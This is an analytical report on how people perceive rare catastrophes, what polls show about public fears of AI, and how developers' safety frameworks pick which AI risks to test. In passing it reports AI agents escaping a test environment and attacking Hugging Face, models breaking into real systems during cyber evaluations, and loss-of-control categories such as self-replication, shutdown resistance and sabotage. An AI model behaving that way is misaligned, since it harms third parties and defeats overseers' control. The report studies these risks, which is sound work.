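Probability neglect raises the weight of a remote catastrophe because a one-in-a-million chance feels much like a one-in-a-hundred chance. It should also make people undervalue precautions that reduce a danger without eliminating it. A safeguard that cuts the chance of a biological attack from 2% to 1% halves the expected harm, but someone who ignores probability will be just as frightened as before.

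### How much extra weight a small probability gets

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles, offers a way to calculate this effect. It replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p), which is too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. A lower γ gives small probabilities more weight. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69 for losses, using choices between sums of money. With that value, a probability of 1% gets a weight of about 4.0%, and a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a weight of about 0.17%, or 17 times the probability itself. Above a probability of roughly 38%, the weight is lower than the probability, so a 99% chance gets a weight of only 94.5%.

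The theory also assumes that each additional loss hurts less than the one before, so a loss of size x feels bad in proportion to x^α. The 1992 estimate of α was 0.88. When a catastrophe is both very unlikely and very large, this assumption lowers its weight while the other raises it.

In the earlier example, 1,000 certain deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance of 10 million deaths have the same expected harm. The felt badness of the certain loss is 1,000^0.88, or about 437. The felt badness of the catastrophe is 10,000,000^0.88, or about 1.45 million, and multiplying this by its weight of 0.00173 gives about 2,500. A person who fits the theory would therefore treat the possible catastrophe as nearly six times as serious as the certain deaths.

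That result depends on the difference between α and γ. For a small probability, w(p) is close to p^γ, and a catastrophe with the same expected deaths as a certain loss must kill 1/p times as many people. Its weight relative to the certain loss is therefore about (1/p)^(α − γ), which is more than 1 if α is greater than γ and less than 1 if α is smaller. With an α of 0.5 and the same γ, the 10 million possible deaths would have about a sixth of the weight of the 1,000 certain ones.

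The 1992 estimates come from gambles with money, so they can't show which of these describes people's reactions to mass deaths. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* predicts that the weighting curve bends more for emotional outcomes, which in this formula means a lower γ and more weight for remote catastrophes. But emotion may also lower α. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish valuing something by calculation, where a larger quantity keeps adding value, from valuing it by feeling, where people respond to the kind of thing at stake and much less to its quantity.

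If people judge catastrophes by feeling, their concern will grow much more slowly than the number of victims. A million deaths may feel hardly worse than a hundred thousand. Emotion would then make people worry about catastrophes in general, but little more about one that kills everybody than about a large one that doesn't.

The formula is also unreliable for very small probabilities. People tend to either ignore such risks or greatly overrate them, and a smooth curve can't describe both reactions. People may give a remote catastrophe too much weight mainly when something has made them think about it.

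### Disasters that nobody has experienced

Researchers told participants the probabilities in the experiments on shocks and side effects. In ordinary life, people often have to learn probabilities from experience, and they then tend to give rare events too little weight. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed in 2004 that people who sampled a gamble's outcomes chose as if they underweighted rare events, whereas people who read a description of the same gamble overweighted them.

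One reason is that a small sample often contains no rare events. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an engineer has about a 67% chance (0.99^40) of never seeing one in a 40-year career. An engineer who relied on experience alone would then conclude that the risk was zero. Someone who saw a single disaster in those 40 years would estimate the risk at 2.5% a year, which is too high. Most of the engineers would underestimate the danger, even though the errors average out over many separate careers.

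A national catastrophe is different because everyone sees it at once. People who rely on experience would then worry too little for long periods, then suddenly too much. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite surveys in which people judged a natural hazard more accurately when its last major occurrence was recent, which suggests that memory of a disaster also fades.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2008 book chapter that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has ever encountered it. He explains the heuristic involved in *Availability*, an essay on Read the Sequences.

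People may also underestimate disasters that grow by multiplication. Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Their median estimate was 2,250, while a second group, who saw the same numbers in ascending order, had a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated too little. The experiment involved only arithmetic, but someone who thought about an epidemic in the same way would greatly underestimate its eventual size.

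A lack of experience doesn't always make people complacent. Nobody in the United States had died of smallpox since 1949, but the students in the causes-of-death study estimated on average that it killed 88 people a year. Nuclear power is an even clearer case, because some respondents in *Rating the Risks* expected a nuclear disaster to kill many thousands of people, though no reactor accident of that size had happened.

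Such cases are compatible with the availability heuristic, because Tversky and Kahneman's definition includes examples that people construct as well as ones they recall. People can picture a hazard that has no history by drawing on images from elsewhere, as they did with nuclear power and the mushroom cloud. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds best for catastrophes that are both unprecedented and hard to picture.

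### How fear spreads

Most people learn about rare disasters from one another and from the news, so a society's reaction can be much larger or smaller than its members' separate judgments would suggest. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein described one way this happens, the availability cascade. When some people voice alarm about a hazard, others can think of examples more easily. They take the alarm as evidence and repeat it, or keep quiet about their doubts to avoid seeming callous. Each round makes the danger seem more plausible, even if nobody has learned anything new about it.

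In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a broader framework, in which scientists, journalists, officials, activists and friends strengthen or weaken information about a hazard as they pass it on. The effect depends on the volume and drama of the coverage, disputes between experts and the symbols people attach to the hazard. The public response then has its own effects, such as new regulations, lower sales and distrust of similar technologies.

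Kasperson and colleagues' main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They judged that the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation and reduced the operation of reactors worldwide. It also increased opposition to nuclear power, and perhaps to chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. They thought that few accidents in American history had been so costly to society.

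Fear caused only part of that cost. The accident wrecked an expensive reactor, which would have been a heavy loss even if the public had stayed calm. People also learned something from it about how well the industry understood its machines. Kasperson and colleagues call this an event's "signal value". A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people understand trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system may suggest that worse is coming. A strong reaction to an accident without deaths can therefore be reasonable if the accident shows that a catastrophe is more likely than people had thought.

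Some of the response to Three Mile Island may have added to the danger. Operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

Social processes can also reduce the response to a hazard. Kasperson and colleagues point to the public's lack of interest in indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, all well-documented dangers. Their framework is more useful for explaining a reaction afterwards than for forecasting it, because they don't offer a tested way to predict which hazards will get too much attention and which too little.

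Public concern can influence the risk assessors themselves. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was studying ethylene dibromide, a pesticide also present in emissions from leaded petrol. The public was worried about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that the emissions were a significant source too. As a result, the public heard about the cancer risk from food and water but not from the air.

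Fear can cause deaths as well as financial costs. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove long distances instead, which is more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared the number of fatal crashes over the following year with a baseline from earlier years, and estimated that about 1,500 people had died on the roads because they chose to drive rather than fly.

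The extra crashes are easier to establish than the reason for them. Some travellers may have driven to avoid longer waits at airports. Other researchers have argued that stress after the attacks made people drive less safely, particularly in the north-east. Deaths from either cause would be a consequence of the attacks, but not of people exaggerating the risk of flying. Even those who avoided planes out of fear could not have known in September 2001 that no similar attacks would follow. The death toll is therefore better evidence that fear can do harm than that this fear was irrational.

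### AI catastrophes known from fiction and warnings

These mechanisms give reasons to expect people to overweight an AI catastrophe. Films have supplied vivid examples of machines turning on their makers, and public disagreement between experts can add to the alarm. Once people picture such an event, they may pay little attention to its probability. AI is also unfamiliar, and a minor accident in an unfamiliar system can have a high signal value.

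Genetic engineering followed a similar course in the 1970s. Molecular biologists restrained their own research on recombinant DNA because of dangers that were still hypothetical, and at first people praised them for it. As the debate grew heated, the most frightening scenarios got the widest publicity, and many participants forgot that nobody knew whether the dangers were real.

There are equally good reasons to expect people to underweight a rare catastrophe. Most people's direct experience of AI consists of many uses in which nothing terrible happens, and this kind of experience leads people to neglect rare events. If they find the technology useful, the affect heuristic will lower their estimate of its risks. And if their concern barely grows with the number of victims, they will give human extinction little more weight than a smaller disaster. This may be why the German respondents rated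 the destruction of humanity about as risky as AI deciding on loans, though they also thought such destruction unlikely.

Which tendency is stronger probably depends on how much attention a scenario is getting. In quiet periods, experience likely keeps concern low until a film, a warning or an accident quickly raises it. If so, polls taken just after an AI incident will overstate how worried people usually are, and polls taken in a quiet year will understate how strongly they could react.

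The effect probably also differs between risk domains. People can use epidemics they have lived through to imagine a biological attack, but they have mostly fiction to help them imagine loss of control. Fiction makes a scenario easy to picture, but it may also make it easy to dismiss. Scenarios that are neither familiar nor dramatic, such as a gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems, probably get the least weight, however harmful they might be.

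## Which AI harms does the public fear most and want addressed?

Opinion polls are the most direct evidence of the public pressure that could influence which AI risks institutions assess, but their results depend heavily on the type of question. Some pollsters name a threat and ask people to rate it, others make people choose between threats, and a few ask whether people would give something up to reduce one.

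Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of American adults released on 30 September, includes all three kinds of question. It found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Most of the other evidence suggests that Americans fear other AI harms more than extinction, though the 73% figure alone might suggest otherwise.

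### Rating a named threat

Most people say they are concerned about almost any threat that a pollster names. In a March 2026 YouGov poll about the effects of technology in general, Americans were concerned about misinformation (84%), personal privacy (83%), children's development (79%) and government surveillance (76%). A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025 asked specifically about AI. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reported that 77% worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, 71% that it would put too many people permanently out of work, and two-thirds that people would abandon relationships for AI companions, while 61% worried about how much electricity it needs.

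Polls can find high concern about many AI harms at once partly because respondents don't have to choose between them. Someone can worry about both privacy and jobs, whereas a government that spends money on one has less for the other. Naming a threat in a question can also make it seem more likely, because people tend to judge risks that come to mind easily as more probable (the availability heuristic). Pollsters also usually combine "very" and "somewhat" concerned, so a mildly worried person counts the same as a terrified one.

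Britons seem more likely to express concern about AI when a survey asks about it directly than when they have to name threats themselves. When YouGov asked directly in December 2025, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. In a separate survey, British adults were asked to name, unprompted, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. Only about 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. The questions aren't equivalent, since someone can worry about AI without putting it in their top three, but the difference is very large.

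Pollsters who ask about the same threat can also get very different results. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans to rate several possible consequences of the growth of AI, and a third saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

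| Poll | Question | Broad answer | Strongest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate | 37% significant or almost certain |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | – | 33% high |
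| YouGov, March 2026 | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned | 14% very concerned |

The broad answers run from 41% to 73%, but the strongest answers in the September and October polls all lie between 33% and 38%. That range is probably a better guide than the 73% to how many Americans take the possibility of extinction very seriously. YouGov's figures may be lower because it asked about technology in general, and about a technology that *will* end the human race rather than one that could threaten it. This may also be because it asked before a summer of incidents and warnings about AI.

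### Choosing between threats

Asking people to choose their biggest concern reveals more about their priorities than asking them to rate each concern separately, but only among the harms pollsters list. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% job losses. In Reuters/Ipsos ratings from the previous summer, by contrast, more people were concerned about jobs than about electricity.

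Quinnipiac's question asking people to choose between human misuse and autonomous agents is more relevant to catastrophes, and another September poll gave a similar result. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but even more worried about people using them to do harm.

Most of them may not have had terrorism in mind, since "harm to humanity" in Quinnipiac's question could cover anything from an engineered pandemic to fraud on a vast scale. In May 2026 YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask British people open questions about AI, and 32% brought up misuse and online harms. The AI-written summary of that topic lists fraud, scams, crime, deepfakes and abusive or manipulative content, but doesn't mention weapons.

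Chapman University in California compares Americans' fears of AI with their other fears. In its latest data, from spring 2026, AI fears were in the top ten for the first time. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Both ranked above cyberterrorism. AI replacing workers and AI harming personal relationships were lower in the top 25.

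Chapman builds this ranking from separate ratings of how much each thing frightens people, so respondents didn't have to choose between AI and a world war. A world war came second, which shows that fears of mass death can rank near the top of such a list, but the AI fears in the top ten were about politics and the economy.

### Accepting a cost

Quinnipiac's 86% may overstate the public's willingness to make sacrifices, since people who already want slower AI development give up nothing by accepting it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly.

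Support for a complete pause also seems to depend on the alternatives, and many people who support one when it is the only proposal would apparently accept something milder. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, found that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing to reduce the risks and continuing for the benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow down.

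Existing polls show that people want AI to be safer, but not which assessments they would pay for first. No pollster seems to have asked the public to divide a testing budget between, say, biological attacks, fraud and discrimination. Pollsters could also ask which danger people would choose to reduce if they had to give up money or a useful product in return.

### Whether extinction warnings distract people

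Some critics argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

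Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

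In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Job losses, misinformation and bias remained their main concerns even after they read about extinction.

The warnings raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, when they should have fallen if the warnings had distracted people from those harms. The 0.12-point rise was not significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

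The main sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read the warnings rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

A few alarming headlines therefore probably don't make people care less about discrimination or fraud. Participants saw only five headlines, so the experiments are weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. The main results also come from separate ratings, where people can raise one score without lowering another. Risks are more likely to compete where resources are limited, such as in a legislature's timetable or a testing budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against individuals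 being distracted, but not as evidence about institutions' agendas and funding.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls the claim that discussing extinction distracts from immediate harms largely unsupported, because attention to those harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of extinction. But attention to both risks could grow while extinction still took a larger share of assessment effort.

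### Whether the 2026 incidents changed opinion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In its report on the Politico poll, the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited the attack as one reason for alarm. If the availability heuristic affects opinion on AI, news of the attack should make people more afraid. Testing this requires polls that asked identical questions before and after the attack, because a change in wording can easily shift answers more than an event does.

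When Quinnipiac asked one such question in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 percentage points more than in April 2025 (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). In September the figure was 53%. So pessimism had grown considerably before the break-in and did not grow afterwards.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 46% of Americans were confident in AI to act in the public interest in August 2026, almost unchanged since late 2024. But Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44% over that period, while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. A frightening example should push both parties in the same direction, so the reversal suggests that people take their views of AI partly from politics. President Trump, a Republican, has opposed slowing the technology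 down.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing human extinction rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%. The break-in can't explain all of the increase, because YouGov had already found concern rising among Americans during 2025.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Public First collected its answers in September while warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic, another AI developer, were in the headlines. Any rise in fear that month could have been a reaction to those warnings rather than to the attack. Fear of AI was also already widespread in May 2023, when 61% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten humanity's future, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future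 at risk*.

Public opinion about AI can change quickly without a disaster. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, as people were getting to know ChatGPT. It then stayed between 50% and 52% until June 2026, just before the break-in.

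These comparisons offer little support for an availability effect, but they are not a good test of one. An attack on a technology company gives people little reason to expect more harm in their daily lives, so Quinnipiac's question could easily miss a new fear of autonomous agents. A better test would repeat a question about AI systems attacking people or computers on their own. Repeated questions are scarce because most surveys of opinion on AI cover a single moment, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes.

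### How mass-casualty harms compare with the rest

The October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos is especially useful because respondents rated extinction and more ordinary harms on the same scale. 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% of greater economic inequality, compared with 33% for extinction. The summer's news may explain some of hacking's lead, but there is no earlier version of the question to check this against.

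"High risk" could mean that a harm is likely or that it would be severe. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks separately. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical harms but would be considerably more damaging if they happened.

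Their list also included misuse, such as AI weapons used by terrorists. Relative to other risks, voters considered misuse more likely and more damaging than the experts did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether terrorism had made the voters too alarmed or the experts were too complacent about their own field. The experts may not have been typical, since only 120 of the 8,000 invited researchers agreed to take part.

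Hoes and Gilardi's participants, by contrast, rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about the same. This may be because a scale from 1 to 10 leaves little room between a serious social problem and the end of humanity. The similar ratings would also fit with how people's concern tends to grow much more slowly than the number of victims.

People who consider a catastrophe unlikely may still want the government to prevent it first. The Associated Press and NORC came closer to measuring this by asking what the government should prioritise. About 8 in 10 Americans called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, about as many said the same of protecting workers, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also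 mentioned the killer robots of *Terminator*.

Of the concerns near the top of these lists, human control comes closest to a concern about mass casualties, but it is broader. People who want humans to stay in charge may be thinking of a court or a hospital rather than an AI system that kills millions. Many of the Germans who rated particular uses of AI probably had such everyday settings in mind.

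Americans take mass-casualty scenarios seriously but don't generally put them first. About a third see a grave risk of extinction, while roughly twice as many see a high risk of hacking or mass unemployment. An agency that followed the polls would spend heavily on cyberattacks, jobs and keeping AI under human control, with no clear mandate to put extinction above them. Economic fears are also prominent in Britain, where King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people worried about AI's economic impact. There is much less evidence from other countries.

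The largest gap in the polling is on biological attack. The polls of the general public didn't name biological or chemical weapons, and "terrorist AI weapons" could mean pathogens, poisons or armed drones. People may strongly support testing AI systems for biological and chemical dangers, but these polls can't show whether they would want that done before testing for fraud or discrimination.

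## Do the most dreaded AI risks get the most assessment, and is dread the reason?

AI developers' safety frameworks feature biological weapons prominently and leave out ordinary fraud and discrimination. Widely used public tests of AI do nearly the reverse. So whether dreaded risks get the most assessment depends on whose assessment we count. The amount of assessment is also hard to measure, because developers don't generally publish how much money or staff time they spend on each area of risk.

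A published framework is only a rough guide to that spending. In late July 2026, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed the most serious risks from its models and gave the team's biological and cyber work to other groups. The company kept the framework the team had worked on, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report based on the Financial Times, so someone who read only the framework would not have known about the change.

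### What developers' frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing its most capable models for three "tracked" kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the High level in any of them until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A separate list of "research" categories covers dangers that OpenAI thinks it can't yet measure or model well enough. The framework is about severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

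The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the institutions relying on them, and one concerns the automation of research. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers similar domains and adds harmful manipulation.

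The table compares these two companies' own policies with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties.

| Risk domain | OpenAI, own policy | Anthropic, own policy | OpenAI, legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | No separate threshold | Covered, but still developing threat models |
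| Cyberattack | Tracked | No separate threshold | Covered |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Covered under loss of control |
| AI acting against its developers | Research only | Threshold | Covered, mostly exploratory |
| Manipulation of the public | Removed in 2025 | No separate threshold | Covered, exploratory |
| Ordinary fraud | No category | No threshold | No category |
| Discrimination | No category | No threshold | No category |

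Companies may still do a good deal of testing in domains where they have no threshold. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but it runs cyber evaluations, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic's models broke into real systems during some of them. OpenAI also studies bias and emotional well-being outside its framework. The frameworks are therefore better evidence of which dangers can delay a release than of everything a company tests.

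With that qualification, the frameworks mostly favour domains that would probably score high on dread risk, most clearly biological attack. The main exception is automated AI research, which doesn't kill anyone directly or sound like a disaster. Both companies include it partly because it could bring on other dangers too quickly for anyone to control.

### What the law requires

Legislators have also concentrated on large, sudden harms. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's legal framework includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The law also counts serious injuries. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries,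 or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

California's threshold counts deaths only if they result from a single incident, so sixty deaths in one attack would exceed it, but sixty deaths in sixty separate accidents would not. The law's definition therefore includes catastrophic potential, which is one of the components of dread risk. Legislators may have included it because they found mass deaths more dreadful, or because they thought existing law on negligence and product safety already dealt with scattered deaths.

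The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A recital to the act, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces, mentions weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models, but also discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. The Code of Practice, which gives developers a way to show that they comply with the act, names only four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must consider other risks too, but they don't always have to assess discrimination.

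The emphasis on sudden events also fits poorly with much of the academic literature. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* draws on 86 documents and sorts the large-scale risks in them into 13 categories, including discrimination, economic disruption and concentration of power. It concludes that such risks tend to build up gradually. A threshold for single incidents will therefore miss many of them, however severe they become.

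### What published benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's Code of Practice. More than half of the relevant questions tested whether models make things up. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, which are the capabilities most relevant to loss of control.

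Public benchmarks therefore neglect some of the domains that frameworks put first, though other tests may cover them. Developers and governments keep many tests for biological and cyber capabilities private, partly because the questions could help an attacker, and *Bench-2-CoP* looked at popular general benchmarks rather than specialised ones. Benchmark designers may also dread these risks but find them harder to test. A university group can write thousands of factual questions cheaply, whereas a realistic test of sabotage needs engineers, computing power and often a developer's cooperation.

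*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found a similar division of labour. It examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 post-release evaluations. Developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Academics and non-profit organisations covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. A shift towards catastrophic risks could have caused the decline, but so could greater commercial secrecy, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

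Writers who list AI risks don't mention mass-casualty harms most often either. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues) collected 777 risks from 43 published classifications. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of the classifications, compromised privacy in 61%, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm together in 54%. AI pursuing goals of its own appeared in 46%, and fraud and scams in 34%. These percentages count a classification the same whether it gives a risk one line or fifty pages. They do show that people who classify AI risks were well aware of discrimination, and that developers who gave it no threshold had not simply overlooked it.

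### How the selection criteria compare with dread

OpenAI has five criteria for choosing which capabilities to track, and a capability must meet all of them. If dread risk and unknown risk determined the choice, the criteria should resemble the components of those two factors, and some of them do.

| OpenAI's criterion | Closest component | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible: someone can identify a causal path to severe harm | Poorly understood (unknown risk) | Opposite |
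| Measurable: tests can track the capability behind the harm | Unobservable (unknown risk) | Opposite |
| Severe: the harm could reach the level OpenAI has defined | Catastrophic potential and fatal consequences (dread risk) | Close |
| Net new: the harm was not possible in this form with older tools | New (unknown risk) | Close |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can remedy it | Uncontrollable (dread risk); delayed effects (unknown risk) | "Irremediable" is close to uncontrollable, "instantaneous" is the opposite of delayed |

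The resemblance is therefore stronger for dread risk than for unknown risk. OpenAI selects for new dangers, but a harm that nobody can observe or explain would fail two of its five criteria. The criteria also omit several other components: unfairness, whether the people exposed accepted the risk, and the gut feeling that the original dread scale measured.

Even the close matches can't show that dread influenced the choice, because the definition of dread risk includes catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. An assessor who felt no fear and picked the domains where the most people could die would still choose many dreaded hazards.

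The other two criteria that seem close also have a rationale that doesn't involve fear. Finding an irreversible harm in advance is more valuable than finding a gradual one, because people can often correct a gradual harm after they notice it. And a developer has more reason to examine what its product makes newly possible than dangers that already existed.

OpenAI seems to consider probability only after it selects a domain to assess. To be selected, a domain needs a plausible path to severe harm, but OpenAI sets no minimum probability, so a path with a one-in-a-million chance could qualify as easily as one with a one-in-ten chance. This looks like probability neglect, but assessors often have to study a domain before they can estimate its probability, and requiring the estimate first would exclude the domains they know least about. In its legal framework, OpenAI says that it estimates both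 severity and probability for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

### Which explanation fits the choices best

OpenAI's April 2025 changes are a better test than the criteria alone, because the company moved some domains up and others down and explained why.

Nuclear weapons are the most useful case because they suggest that neither dread nor severity alone determined which risks OpenAI tracks. Nuclear power was the most dreaded of the 30 hazards in the psychometric studies, and people probably dread nuclear weapons at least as much. A nuclear explosion in a city would also far exceed OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Yet OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked list to its research list. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study weapons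 development outside a classified setting.

The move is weaker evidence about assessment effort as a whole. OpenAI said it would prioritise research on nuclear risks and consult national security officials, and it still tests whether its models refuse dangerous requests about weapons. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test its models for nuclear dangers. People with the right clearance may have taken over some of the work.

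OpenAI also split a category called "model autonomy". It kept self-improvement on the tracked list and moved autonomous replication, in which an AI system survives, copies itself and resists shutdown, to the research list. Replicating AI is much more like the machines of science fiction, but OpenAI again prioritized the danger it could measure. It explained that the threat models for replication were not yet mature enough and that self-improvement could cause a rapid acceleration that would be hard to track.

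Anthropic made a similar choice for a similar reason. Its threshold for automated research could apply to several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now it evaluates only AI research, partly because AI systems are probably better at it than at the other fields, and partly because it is "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains". Weapons development sounds more frightening, but Anthropic chose the field its own staff understand best. Another reason it gave was that faster AI research could hasten all the other threats.

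Ease of testing can't fully explain companies' choices, though. Biological capability is expensive to test well. OpenAI's evaluations cover five stages of making a biological threat, from the initial idea to release, and the company may supplement them with laboratory studies by outside specialists. Testing a chatbot for biased answers is far cheaper. If companies only wanted easy tests, they would set a threshold for discrimination before setting one for biology. Their decisions fit better with the idea that they first narrow the list to sufficiently severe risks, then choose among those by how well they can test them.

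A developer's ability to prevent the harm also seems to matter. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet the definition of severe harm, and because the company thought many of the remedies had to come from society as a whole. A company can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens, but it can't easily tell a political consultant's legitimate draft from one for a deceptive campaign. The same reasoning could apply to discrimination in hiring, which depends partly on how an employer uses the model. But developers control the model's training, so they can't pass all the responsibility to employers.

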